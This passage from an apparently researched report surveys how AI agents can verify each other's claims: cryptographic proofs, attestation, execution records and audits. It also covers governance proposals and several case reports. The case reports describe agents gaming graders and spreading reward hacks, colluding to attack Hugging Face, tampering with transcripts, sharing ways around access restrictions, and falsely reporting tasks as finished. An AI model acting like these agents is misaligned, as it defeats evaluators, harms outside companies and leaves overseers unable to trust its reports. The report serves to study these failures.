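The other experiment tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and the other models 17 to 36% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the models could weigh the evidence but failed to pool it. Groups of people often fail in the same way, because members don't mention what only they know or don't press the point once the others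 agree.

Making agents more suspicious would help protect them from liars but make it harder for them to pool facts. Suppose the retailer's agent asks four others about the translation company. Three recommend it, and the fourth reports that it mistranslated safety warnings. If the retailer's agent distrusts lone dissenters, a competitor can't mislead it with a false report, but it will also ignore a true report from the only agent that knows about a problem.

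The listener in the scout experiment could catch the liar because other scouts had described the same roads. When only one agent knows a fact, no other agent can confirm or contradict it. The retailer's agent therefore needs a way to check the claim itself, whatever it thinks of the agent that made it.

### Proving a balance without revealing it

Cryptography can provide such a check for some claims. Suppose the translation company wants to know that the retailer can pay €1,000 before it starts work. The retailer has €7,400 in the bank but doesn't want to reveal this, in case the price goes up. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system for claims of this type. In the translation deal, a similar method would work as follows:

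1. The bank puts the balance *v* into a commitment, C = *v*G + *r*H. G and H are public constants (points on an elliptic curve), and *r* is a secret random number.
2. The bank signs C together with the retailer's name and the date, and gives *v* and *r* to the retailer's agent.
3. The retailer's agent sends C and the signature to the translation company, which checks the signature and subtracts the price. The result, C − 1,000G, is a commitment to the money left after payment.
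4. The retailer's agent proves that this hidden remainder is not negative.

The commitment hides the balance because every possible balance has some *r* that produces the same C. The retailer also can't pretend that C contains a different balance, because it would need to find another balance and *r* that produce the same C. That would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is believed to be infeasible for numbers of this size.

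For the last step, the agent writes the remainder in binary and makes a separate commitment to each digit. If a digit is 0, its commitment is a secret multiple of H. If it is 1, its commitment minus G is a secret multiple of H. For each digit, the agent proves that it knows the secret multiplier in one of these two cases, without revealing which. The translation company then checks that the digits add up to the remainder. A negative remainder can't pass, because no set of 32 binary digits adds up to it.

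Gopalakrishna gives a small example of how to prove knowledge of a secret without revealing it. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by 23. The secret is 7, and the public number is 13, the remainder of 2⁷.

- The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
- The checker replies with a random challenge, 5.
- The prover calculates 3 + 5 × 7 = 38. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 5.
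- The checker confirms that 2⁵ and 8 × 13⁵ both leave 9.

Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use so many challenges that a guess is almost certain to fail. The exchange also reveals nothing about the secret, because anyone who knew the challenge in advance could invent a convincing exchange without knowing the secret. In practice, the agent derives the challenge from a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, so it can send the whole proof at once. Gopalakrishna's system includes the order number in the hash, so nobody can reuse the proof for another order.

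A compressed version of this proof, for numbers of up to 32 bits, was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1 millisecond to check. Gopalakrishna used it to show that a client's $7.35 million order was below a $10 million limit. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports similar speeds for proving a fact about an agent's certified list of tools without revealing the whole list.

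The balance proof doesn't show that the retailer will pay. The retailer could spend the money an hour later or show the same balance to ten suppliers, so the translation company may still want escrow. The agent also has to limit how many questions it answers. If it answered for any price the translation company chose, the company could keep narrowing the range and find any balance below €8,192 to the nearest euro in 13 questions.

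### Computing on two secrets

Suppose the retailer would pay up to €1,200 and the translation company would accept as little as €900. Both want to know whether a deal is possible before they start bargaining, but neither wants to reveal its limit.

*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes agents that run on their users' own devices and jointly compute whether a deal is possible. In a simplified version, the retailer's agent encrypts 1,200 with a method that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The translation company's agent subtracts 900 and multiplies the result by a secret positive number, without decrypting anything. The retailer's agent then decrypts the result, sees that it is positive and reports that a deal is possible. The secret multiplier makes it hard for the retailer's agent to work out the €300 gap, and full protocols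 hide more.

In Roy and Singh's prototype, this check took 120 milliseconds on a high-end device. The sender then attached to each offer a proof that the price was within its private limits. Each proof took 80 milliseconds to produce. In simulated negotiations over insurance and business purchases, the agents reached an acceptable deal 87% of the time. Without the initial check, the success rate was 8 percentage points lower because agents wasted time on negotiations that couldn't succeed.

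The proof attached to each offer is useful mainly if the agent's principal signed the limits beforehand. Otherwise, the agent could choose limits to fit the offer. Encryption also doesn't stop the firms from lying about their limits. The translation company can still enter €1,100 instead of €900 in the hope of a better price, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this problem has no complete solution.

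Bargaining can also reveal an agent's limits. Roy and Singh warn that a quick reply suggests an offer is acceptable, while shrinking concessions suggest an agent is close to its limit. Their measurements of lost privacy don't include these clues.

### Checking work inside secure hardware

These methods work better for prices than for 10,000 translations. The two firms could instead agree on a checking program and run it in secure hardware, so that neither has to go first. The translation company would send in its files encrypted, and a language model inside the hardware would read them and release only a score. If the score was high enough, the program would release the files when the escrow account paid.

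The retailer has to be sure that the right program ran. The processor therefore computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that can be traced to a trusted source, usually the chip's manufacturer. The retailer compares this fingerprint with that of the program both firms approved. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that this process, called remote attestation, works without physical access to the machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use secure hardware for biometric checks, and that such hardware can certify facts about AI models with less computation than zero-knowledge proofs.

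Agents can also use attestation to check each other. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which each agent's messages carry a cryptographic summary of its software, including its model and tools. This would help catch an operator that switched a well-rated agent to a cheaper model.

Both firms still have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Someone who breaks the chip's protection may be able to read the translations or forge the certificate. Attestation also shows which program ran but not how well it works, so if the language model misses serious errors, the retailer will receive a genuine certificate for a misleading score.

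### Records of what an agent did

Many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers, so the agent's operator can alter or invent the model's replies. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain. The paper proposes execution records that others can check without trusting the operator.

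Suppose the translation company promised to use a particular model. Its agent and an independent notary must work together to set up the encrypted connection to the model's provider, but only the agent can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange. If the retailer later has doubts, the translation company can reveal the relevant request and reply for the retailer to check against the notary's signature, while keeping its password and other prompts hidden.

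With Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary reply took 1.8 seconds and the first notarised one took 2.5. By the 32nd message, a notarised reply took 6.6 seconds, largely because the agent resent the whole conversation each time. Passing messages through secure hardware took only about 2 seconds, but the hardware then handled them unencrypted. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that used secure hardware for public market data and a notary for its decisions.

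Proving that a model did its calculations correctly is much slower. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) adds that a model can run correctly and still give a wrong answer. If an agent claims to have checked a glossary, a receipt from the glossary software is therefore better evidence than a proof that the model did its calculations correctly.

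An execution record can also be genuine but selective, for example if it shows only the best of many test results. The retailer has to trust the notary too, since a dishonest notary could help forge a record.

### Permission and private audits

If the translation company's agent offers a 30% refund, the retailer may want evidence that the company approved it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype in which an agent proves that a specific plan satisfies a policy, without revealing private details such as its refund limit. The proof took 352 milliseconds to produce and 309 to check, including the time to start the software. The receiving system accepts each proof only once.

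Proof that an agent has permission to act doesn't show what it did. After proving that it may refund €300, the agent could refund €100 or nothing. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández explain that the proof can't prevent this, because the agent produces it before acting. To confirm the refund, the retailer would also need an execution record or its own bank statement. Permission can also expire between the check and the action, as it did when the buyer halved its spending limit after its agent had checked the limit. The prototype doesn't cover delegation either, so it couldn't show that a third agent doing the translations had permission to take the job.

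An outside auditor may need to check many agents without reading their messages. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) describes a system in which an agent tells the auditor how many messages of each type it exchanged and provides a hash of each message. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the counts and hashes match the messages the agent recorded. Jing and Qi report that the system added less than 4.14% overhead to communication, partly because agents produce the proofs after a conversation ends. But their tests allowed only 64 bytes per message, about one short line.

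The hashes could help settle disputes, since a firm that later reveals a message can show that the message hasn't been changed. But the published formula doesn't include a random number, so an auditor could identify a short, predictable message by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results.

Such an audit is far less intrusive than total surveillance but also reveals far less. For example, the auditor might learn that two sellers exchanged five requests and three replies, but not that they had agreed to raise prices.

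The table shows how long some of these methods took. The researchers used different computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

| What the evidence shows | Source | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden number is within a limit | Gopalakrishna | 6.2 ms to produce, 1 ms to check |
| A fact from a signed credential | *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* | 14.7 ms to produce, 13.8 ms to check |
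| An offer is within private limits | Roy and Singh | 80 ms to produce |
| A plan satisfies a policy | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | 352 ms to produce, 309 ms to check |
| A reply came from a particular provider | Grigor and colleagues | 0.7 to 4.8 seconds added per message |

### When the input is false

Simple proofs are already fast enough for most deals between agents. Gopalakrishna considers what he calls source integrity a bigger problem. A proof shows that a statement is true of the committed number, but it doesn't show that the number is correct. If the retailer made its own commitment, it could enter a made-up balance of €7 million and produce a valid proof.

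In the balance example, the bank's signature solves this problem. If the bank didn't offer signed commitments, a program in secure hardware could read the balance over an encrypted connection to the bank. Gopalakrishna designed a way to tie the hardware's certificate to the proof so that nobody can replace either one, but he tested it only with a software imitation of the certificate, not on real hardware. A notarised connection to the bank's website might also work.

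Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that signatures of this kind are sometimes essential. Suppose a company claims that its secret drug molecule passed a series of laboratory tests. To check that the company didn't invent the results, a buyer would have to repeat the tests, which requires a sample that reveals the molecule.

The proof replaces the molecules with a huge table of random bits. Each row stands for a possible secret, and the company claims to know a row that contains only zeros. A dishonest company could pick any row and claim it contains only zeros. The buyer can catch the lie only by looking at that row, but looking would also reveal an honest company's secret. So no zero-knowledge method can work for every claim that depends on an outside source, though one may still exist for some of them.

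The obstacle disappears if the source, here the laboratory, signs its results. The company can then prove to the buyer that it has valid signed results for a molecule it keeps hidden. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and the buyer has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

The same approach is probably the best available for natural language. No formula defines a careful translation, so nobody can prove directly that a translation is careful. But a reviewer could read a sample and sign a score, and the translation company could prove that the score was above 90 without revealing the reviewer's comments. Ordinary software can check narrower claims, such as whether every price and size matches the original. A signed review would also help the lone agent that warned about mistranslated safety instructions, because the retailer's agent could trust the reviewer instead of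 the lone agent.

Information can leak even when the proof itself reveals nothing extra. Gopalakrishna notes that a burst of requests to check order limits could reveal that a firm is trading heavily. Proofs that are easy to produce could also worsen the unravelling problem described earlier.

### If the cryptography fails

Most of these methods depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half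 of 2027.

Gopalakrishna's proofs rely on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, but a large quantum computer could solve it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that their system isn't secure against quantum computers either. The method of Chiesa and colleagues needs only secure hash functions, which are also the basis of one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards.

If someone could solve the discrete logarithm problem, the commitment in the balance example would still hide the retailer's balance, because every balance fits the same commitment. But the retailer could claim that it contained any amount. Someone might also be able to forge the bank's signature if it relied on the same problem. Evidence that firms keep for years is especially vulnerable, because a signature from 2026 would prove little in a 2030 dispute if anyone could forge it by then. Firms can reduce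 this risk by having an independent party date and sign their existing records with a post-quantum method while the old signatures are still reliable.

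## Case reports of agent groups that ran with little supervision

Good evidence is of little use to agents that have no way to act on it. Google DeepMind found an example of this by accident when its researchers let 100 agents work together on mathematics to see how they would collaborate. Some of the agents cheated, and others tried to stop them. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes this swarm, which Baltaji and Varshney mention in their work on bribery.

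### A swarm of mathematicians

The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each had its own workspace. They had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. As Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 472*, the conjectures ranged from simple problems to open questions. The agents could post on a public forum, send each other private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that the grader accepted. They also had a private address for reporting bugs and grievances. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would earn no credit.

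In the first 57 minutes, the swarm solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off an unproved conjecture as proved. Within another 27 minutes, the agents had passed off the remaining 34 problems as solved.

Much of the cheating spread through the library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents that browsed it for good techniques found the fake proofs, worked out why the grader had accepted them and saved the method in their own notes. Agents later also shared the method in messages. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

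| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop it |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The agents that switched to cheating had strategic reasons. They saw fake proofs enter the library without any penalty, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. Each problem also closed permanently once the grader accepted a proof, so an honest agent could work on a real proof for a long time and lose the problem to a cheat that had put in a fraction of the effort.

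### Resistance without power

Several agents reported the cheating, though nobody had asked them to police each other. Prover-beta checked the library, worked out what had happened and warned three other agents privately. It filed bug reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheaters, and wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers had restored the integrity of the contest. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw worked but didn't use it. It told the whole forum that "this conference is a sham", reported the bug and quit. Several whistleblowers and some of the cheaters proposed fixes to the grader.

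None of this stopped the cheating. The bug reports went to an address that nobody read during the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. They could only talk or stop working, and a boycott by honest agents left more of the problems to the cheats.

Self-interest may explain part of the resistance. Honest agents were losing problems to the cheats, so a successful complaint would have helped them with their own task. Ye and Steinhardt's fishing agents were similarly accurate when they reported overfishing, which left them with fewer fish. At least one whistleblower also guessed that the researchers had planted the open problems to test its alignment, and it might have behaved differently if it had thought nobody would look. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but those runs can't show what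 the agents would do in other kinds of work.

Paglieri and colleagues use Ostrom's research to interpret the episode, treating the library as a commons, which everyone can draw on and anyone can spoil. The agents did their own monitoring without being told to, as Ostrom's long-lived communities did, but they lacked those communities' graduated sanctions, ways of resolving conflicts and power to change their own rules. The comparison is limited because Ostrom's fishers and farmers had generations to work out their rules, while these agents had less than half an hour. But it suggests a remedy other than a better grader. The researchers expect agents looking for flaws to have the advantage in any race to patch graders, because they are fast and persistent.

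They also point out that the evidence of cheating spread through the same channels as the cheating itself. Prover-beta could audit the fake proofs only because the library was open to everyone. Without the library and the messages, the flaw would have spread more slowly, but the honest agents could not have found it in others' work.

Cutting off communication between agents may not work. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed to have read-only internet access. Clark reports that they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. An official channel would at least have let someone monitor their messages.

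Even so, 62% of the mathematicians never noticed the fake proofs in a library that was open to all of them. Openness lets agents check each other's work, but someone still has to spend time checking, and in a race for unsolved problems that leaves less time to solve them.

### When agents can remove a proof

DeepMind researchers later gave agents the missing governance tools. *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on December 4, 2026, covers more than 200 simulations with the same number of agents and conjectures, mostly using two newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon. Without the tools, 44 to 50% of proofs were fraudulent, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), much like the 34 of 71 in the first swarm. With the tools, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing an honest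 agent. Again, nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other.

This is some of the best evidence so far that peers can enforce rules among themselves. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because an agent that doubts a proof can check whether it is genuine.

The system also failed when about half the agents belonged to a dishonest coalition, which took over the peer juries that decided sanctions and used them to expel honest agents. The risk of a takeover rises steeply with the coalition's size. If a lottery picked five jurors, dishonest agents would have a majority about 1% of the time when they made up a tenth of the population, 6% when they made up a fifth, and 50% when they made up half. An operator that can copy its agents could easily reach half, so a marketplace that uses peer juries would need to limit how many jurors each principal can supply. Independent juries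 and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better, but someone has to appoint them.

### How one cheat spreads

A case study can't show what caused the cheating to spread, because many things changed at once. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), published in November, isolated some of the causes in 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

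When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it contained a cheat that the system had labelled as accepted, 94% of those that saw it also cheated. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

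Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on Luna. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted honest code, but nothing was labelled. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The gap between those two figures probably overstates a neighbour's influence, because only the agents next to the planted cheat got a cheating neighbour by random assignment. Some agents in the networks may have cheated because honest work kept failing. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The team experiments are stronger evidence of contagion, since Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Cheating also depended on the programming problem. On a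 second problem, none of the networks' 3,055 submissions was a cheat.

Warnings reduced cheating. In the networks, cheating on the first problem reached 30% after three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. In a smaller experiment where agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

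But after the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it gave the cheat no label. This may be why the mathematicians' protests achieved so little. By the time they spoke up, the grader had already accepted fake proofs and put them in the library, where everyone could see them.

Catching cheats didn't prevent further cheating either. An AI reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated themselves. Agents could still see code in the rejected cheats that could pass the faulty test. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the offender, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A marketplace that wants its agents to learn from past violations might do better to publish the ruling without the method used to cheat, although Vaid didn't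 test that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

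OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that an error in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

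The agents cooperated very successfully, though no authority had assigned them to work together. They divided up the work, traded favours and agreed on words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's use of shared systems. After some agents impersonated others, the group adopted a way of signing messages. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, though recruiters sometimes put heavy pressure on them to do so.

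Wijk and colleagues followed one convention as it took hold. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, set up its own mailbox because the board had become too crowded. It told others how to leave messages there, and agents working on the same problem began to use it. The next day, another agent copied the idea from a third mailbox and set up one that eventually held 124 entries. No one imposed the convention or punished agents that ignored it. Agents adopted it because it was useful, which is how a self-enforcing convention should spread.

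This cooperation was collusion, because all of it served to break the rules of the test at the expense of an outside company. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% joined in, partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

There is no public evidence that any agent tried to warn a person or stop the others from carrying out the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI. The agents did restrain each other over tactics. When one proposed using compromised access to contact a real person, another vetoed the plan as "social engineering", and the first agent obeyed.

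The investigation found no whistleblowers, but it could have missed some because it covered only one week of a longer episode. The researchers had six days at OpenAI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, a small fraction of the relevant activity was absent from their data, and agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) adds that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them but have no way to confirm that. They could have missed a single ignored protest, but they almost certainly would have noticed resistance by a quarter of the agents, as occurred in the DeepMind swarm.

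The agents' peers played no part in ending the attack. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on July 12, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Agents among strangers

The agents in these cases mostly dealt with each other. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six that also dealt with people other than their owners. In February 2026, the agents ran around the clock for two weeks with their own email accounts, long-term memory and broad control of their machines. They talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

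In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a password secret from its owner and then to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email software after the researcher approved this more drastic option. Ash announced success, but it had lost access to its own mail and never properly checked that the secret was gone. Other agents passed on unsafe practices or spread damaging claims about someone, and several reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't.

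These cases show that an owner's authority over an agent can fail if a stranger asks persistently enough. They also give a reason to rely on records rather than an agent's own account of its work. However, the researchers let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the software maker's advice. The agents were also not very independent. People prompted most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act alone.

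Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is a much larger group of strangers. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. That number is a poor measure of how many agents independently came to share a norm. Many agents on Moltbook share an owner, so a custom that seems to have caught on among thousands of them might come from the instructions of a few dozen owners.

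### Why some agents resisted and others joined in

The cases differ in what the agents could see and in who had the power to intervene.

| Case | Who could see what | Who could act on it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DeepMind swarm | All agents saw accepted proofs and forum posts | The organisers, who weren't reading complaints | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Second DeepMind study | Agents could review each other's proofs | Juries, which could retract proofs and expel agents | Mostly two Gemini 4 models |
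| Vaid's networks | Each agent saw six neighbours' code | Nobody, though some agents could post warnings | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Hugging Face attack | Agents on the board saw each other's posts | OpenAI, which had switched off its monitoring, and Hugging Face | Mostly one internal OpenAI model |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Owners, agents and researchers saw much of the chat | Owners, and in practice some strangers | Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

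The power to act seems to have mattered more than being able to see what other agents did. In the first DeepMind swarm, the library was open and a quarter of the members objected, but the cheats still took every remaining problem. Only in the second study could agents do more than object, and they succeeded until a coalition took over the juries. Giving that power to a single organisation is also risky. Hyland-Wood and colleagues scripted one simulation so that the organisation holding the only log erased its own agents' offences and filed false reports against its rivals' agents.

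It is harder to say why a quarter of the mathematicians resisted while none of the hackers are known to have. Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those most likely to object may never have seen it. In the DeepMind swarm, by contrast, every agent had access to the library from the start.

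The two groups also had different interests. A fake proof took a problem away from an honest mathematician, whereas agents on the message board expected to gain from each other's discoveries, and the victim was a company that did not take part in the board. If this explains the difference, agents will police each other best when the misconduct harms them, and customers or other outsiders will need someone else to protect them.

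According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more willing to defer to the group. The agents in its test also ran with weaker safeguards against misuse than usual. Any of these differences could explain the result, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

Sharing a model doesn't determine how a group of agents will behave. The mathematicians ran on the same model and split four ways, depending partly on what each had seen and when. On the message board, nearly every active agent joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, attributes only about 5% of the board's activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anderson warns that when something in its surroundings makes one copy go wrong, other copies in the same surroundings are likely to go wrong too. Mixing models might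 limit this, since Luna copied accepted cheats almost every time and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that resists one kind of cheat may spread another.

We can't tell from these cases how often groups of agents go wrong. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, and one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Companies and journalists have little reason to describe a group of agents that shared a code repository for a month without incident, so the published cases would look much the same whether failures were common or very rare. To estimate the rate, someone would have to choose deployments before knowing how they turned out and then report on all of them.

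## What governments and standards bodies propose

Both DeepMind swarms had an open library of proofs, but only in the second could agents remove a fake proof. Governments and standards bodies similarly have to decide who can see what agents do and who can stop them. Their proposals differ in what would be recorded, who could read the records, and what anyone could compel.

### Australia's map of who can act

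Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote a framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They start from the premise that individually safe agents can still form an unsafe system. They describe how groups of agents fail and ask who could prevent each failure, but they do not recommend any laws.

When several firms share a marketplace, each firm controls its own agents, for example by requiring a person's approval for large purchases. The agreement between the firms covers what none of them can settle alone, such as what "delivery" means or when a firm has to report an incident. The marketplace's infrastructure handles whatever software can enforce, such as message formats and quotas.

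An investigator could examine a bad deal without a central record of everything, because each firm would keep and sign a log of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system would let the investigator match the logs. In the translation deal, the supplier's log might show that the supplier passed half the files to a third agent, and the retailer's log might show that the retailer had agreed to this. A signed entry can still be false, but a firm can't easily change it later if the other firm holds a copy or fingerprint of it.

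Reid and colleagues go much further to prevent collusion, suggesting that the agreement require firms to monitor their agents' messages and written reasoning and share monitoring data with the marketplace. This stops short of total surveillance only if firms have a real choice of marketplace. The payment network Swift tested a narrower option in a 2025 trial, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

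Outside any marketplace, nobody can compel much. A firm can limit its agent to a few harmless actions, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. If a fault spread across several marketplaces and registries, no single operator could stop it, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that tried.

### Identity standards in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agent identity. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research into how agents can prove who they are. NIST's guidelines are voluntary.

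*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) outlines a project that would give agents their own identities, link them to the people they act for and log what they do. The standards under consideration include OAuth, which many websites already use to give one service limited access to another. The retailer could give its agent a token, a digital pass for ordering up to €1,000 of translations before Friday, and the translation company's system would check the token before accepting an order. The token could carry a proof that the price is within the limit, so that the company wouldn't learn the most it could charge.

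But the translation deal would probably fall outside the project's first stage, which focuses on agents inside businesses and government agencies and leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources".

The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In a later post based on public comments, NIST observed that identity systems have had many of these difficulties for decades. In October, NIST turned to design principles with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

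*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifiers as one part of a larger set of shared systems that would link actions to agents and their principals, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and repair harm. An identifier could carry a safety certificate as well as a name. Separate channels for agents would let a website block agents during an incident without blocking people, and rollback tools would undo some of the damage.

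Reid and colleagues point out that the technical standards for the identifiers are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no reason to identify agents that people run on their own computers.

An identifier, like the certified names that Friedman and Resnick proposed, doesn't have to make the principal's name public. The issuer could reveal the name only to a court. But if buyers ask the issuer to confirm each identifier, the issuer learns who deals with whom. Credentials that buyers can check themselves avoid this, but make it harder to tell everyone when a credential is no longer valid. Issuers can instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

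### Europe's logs and its limits on data

The European Union's AI Act relies on legal compulsion. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide these systems and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can request a provider's logs if they give reasons. A large firm that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

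These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, limits what firms can put in such logs. An organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as necessary. Suppose an employer's agent screens 300 job applications and questions the applicants' own agents. A complete log would contain 300 people's work histories. But the AI Act requires a record of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, not a copy of everything. The employer could log the agent's version, the criteria it applied and the time of each rejection, and store the applications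 separately with their own deletion date.

This works less well when nobody knows in advance which details will matter. An investigator who suspects discrimination a year later may need the exact wording of an application that the employer has already deleted.

The Act's fines are coercive, but the records are far from total surveillance because the firms keep them. The Act also classifies systems by what people use them for, so the logging duty would not cover the translation deal or most price negotiations.

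### Direct contracts between agents

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a way for AI agents to deal with each other without an intermediary platform. Today, two people's agents usually have to trade through a platform that sets the rules, charges fees and can see both sides. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (Obadia and Greco, 2026) calls for "a pluralistic AI, not a panoptic one", in which agents find each other, negotiate and check commitments directly.

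Each agent would first turn its user's wishes into a security policy, such as "don't reveal my budget". It would then agree on joint rules with the other agent, choose or design a protocol to enforce them, and report to its user with evidence. Because this would take so little effort, agents could bargain over things nobody would negotiate today. A delivery van's agent might pay residents' agents a pollution fee of perhaps two pence for driving down their street.

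Another example is a lender that proves it has deleted a customer's financial history. This is hard to prove because the lender could have copied the data first. To rule that out, the lender would have to read the data only inside secure hardware that never let the data out.

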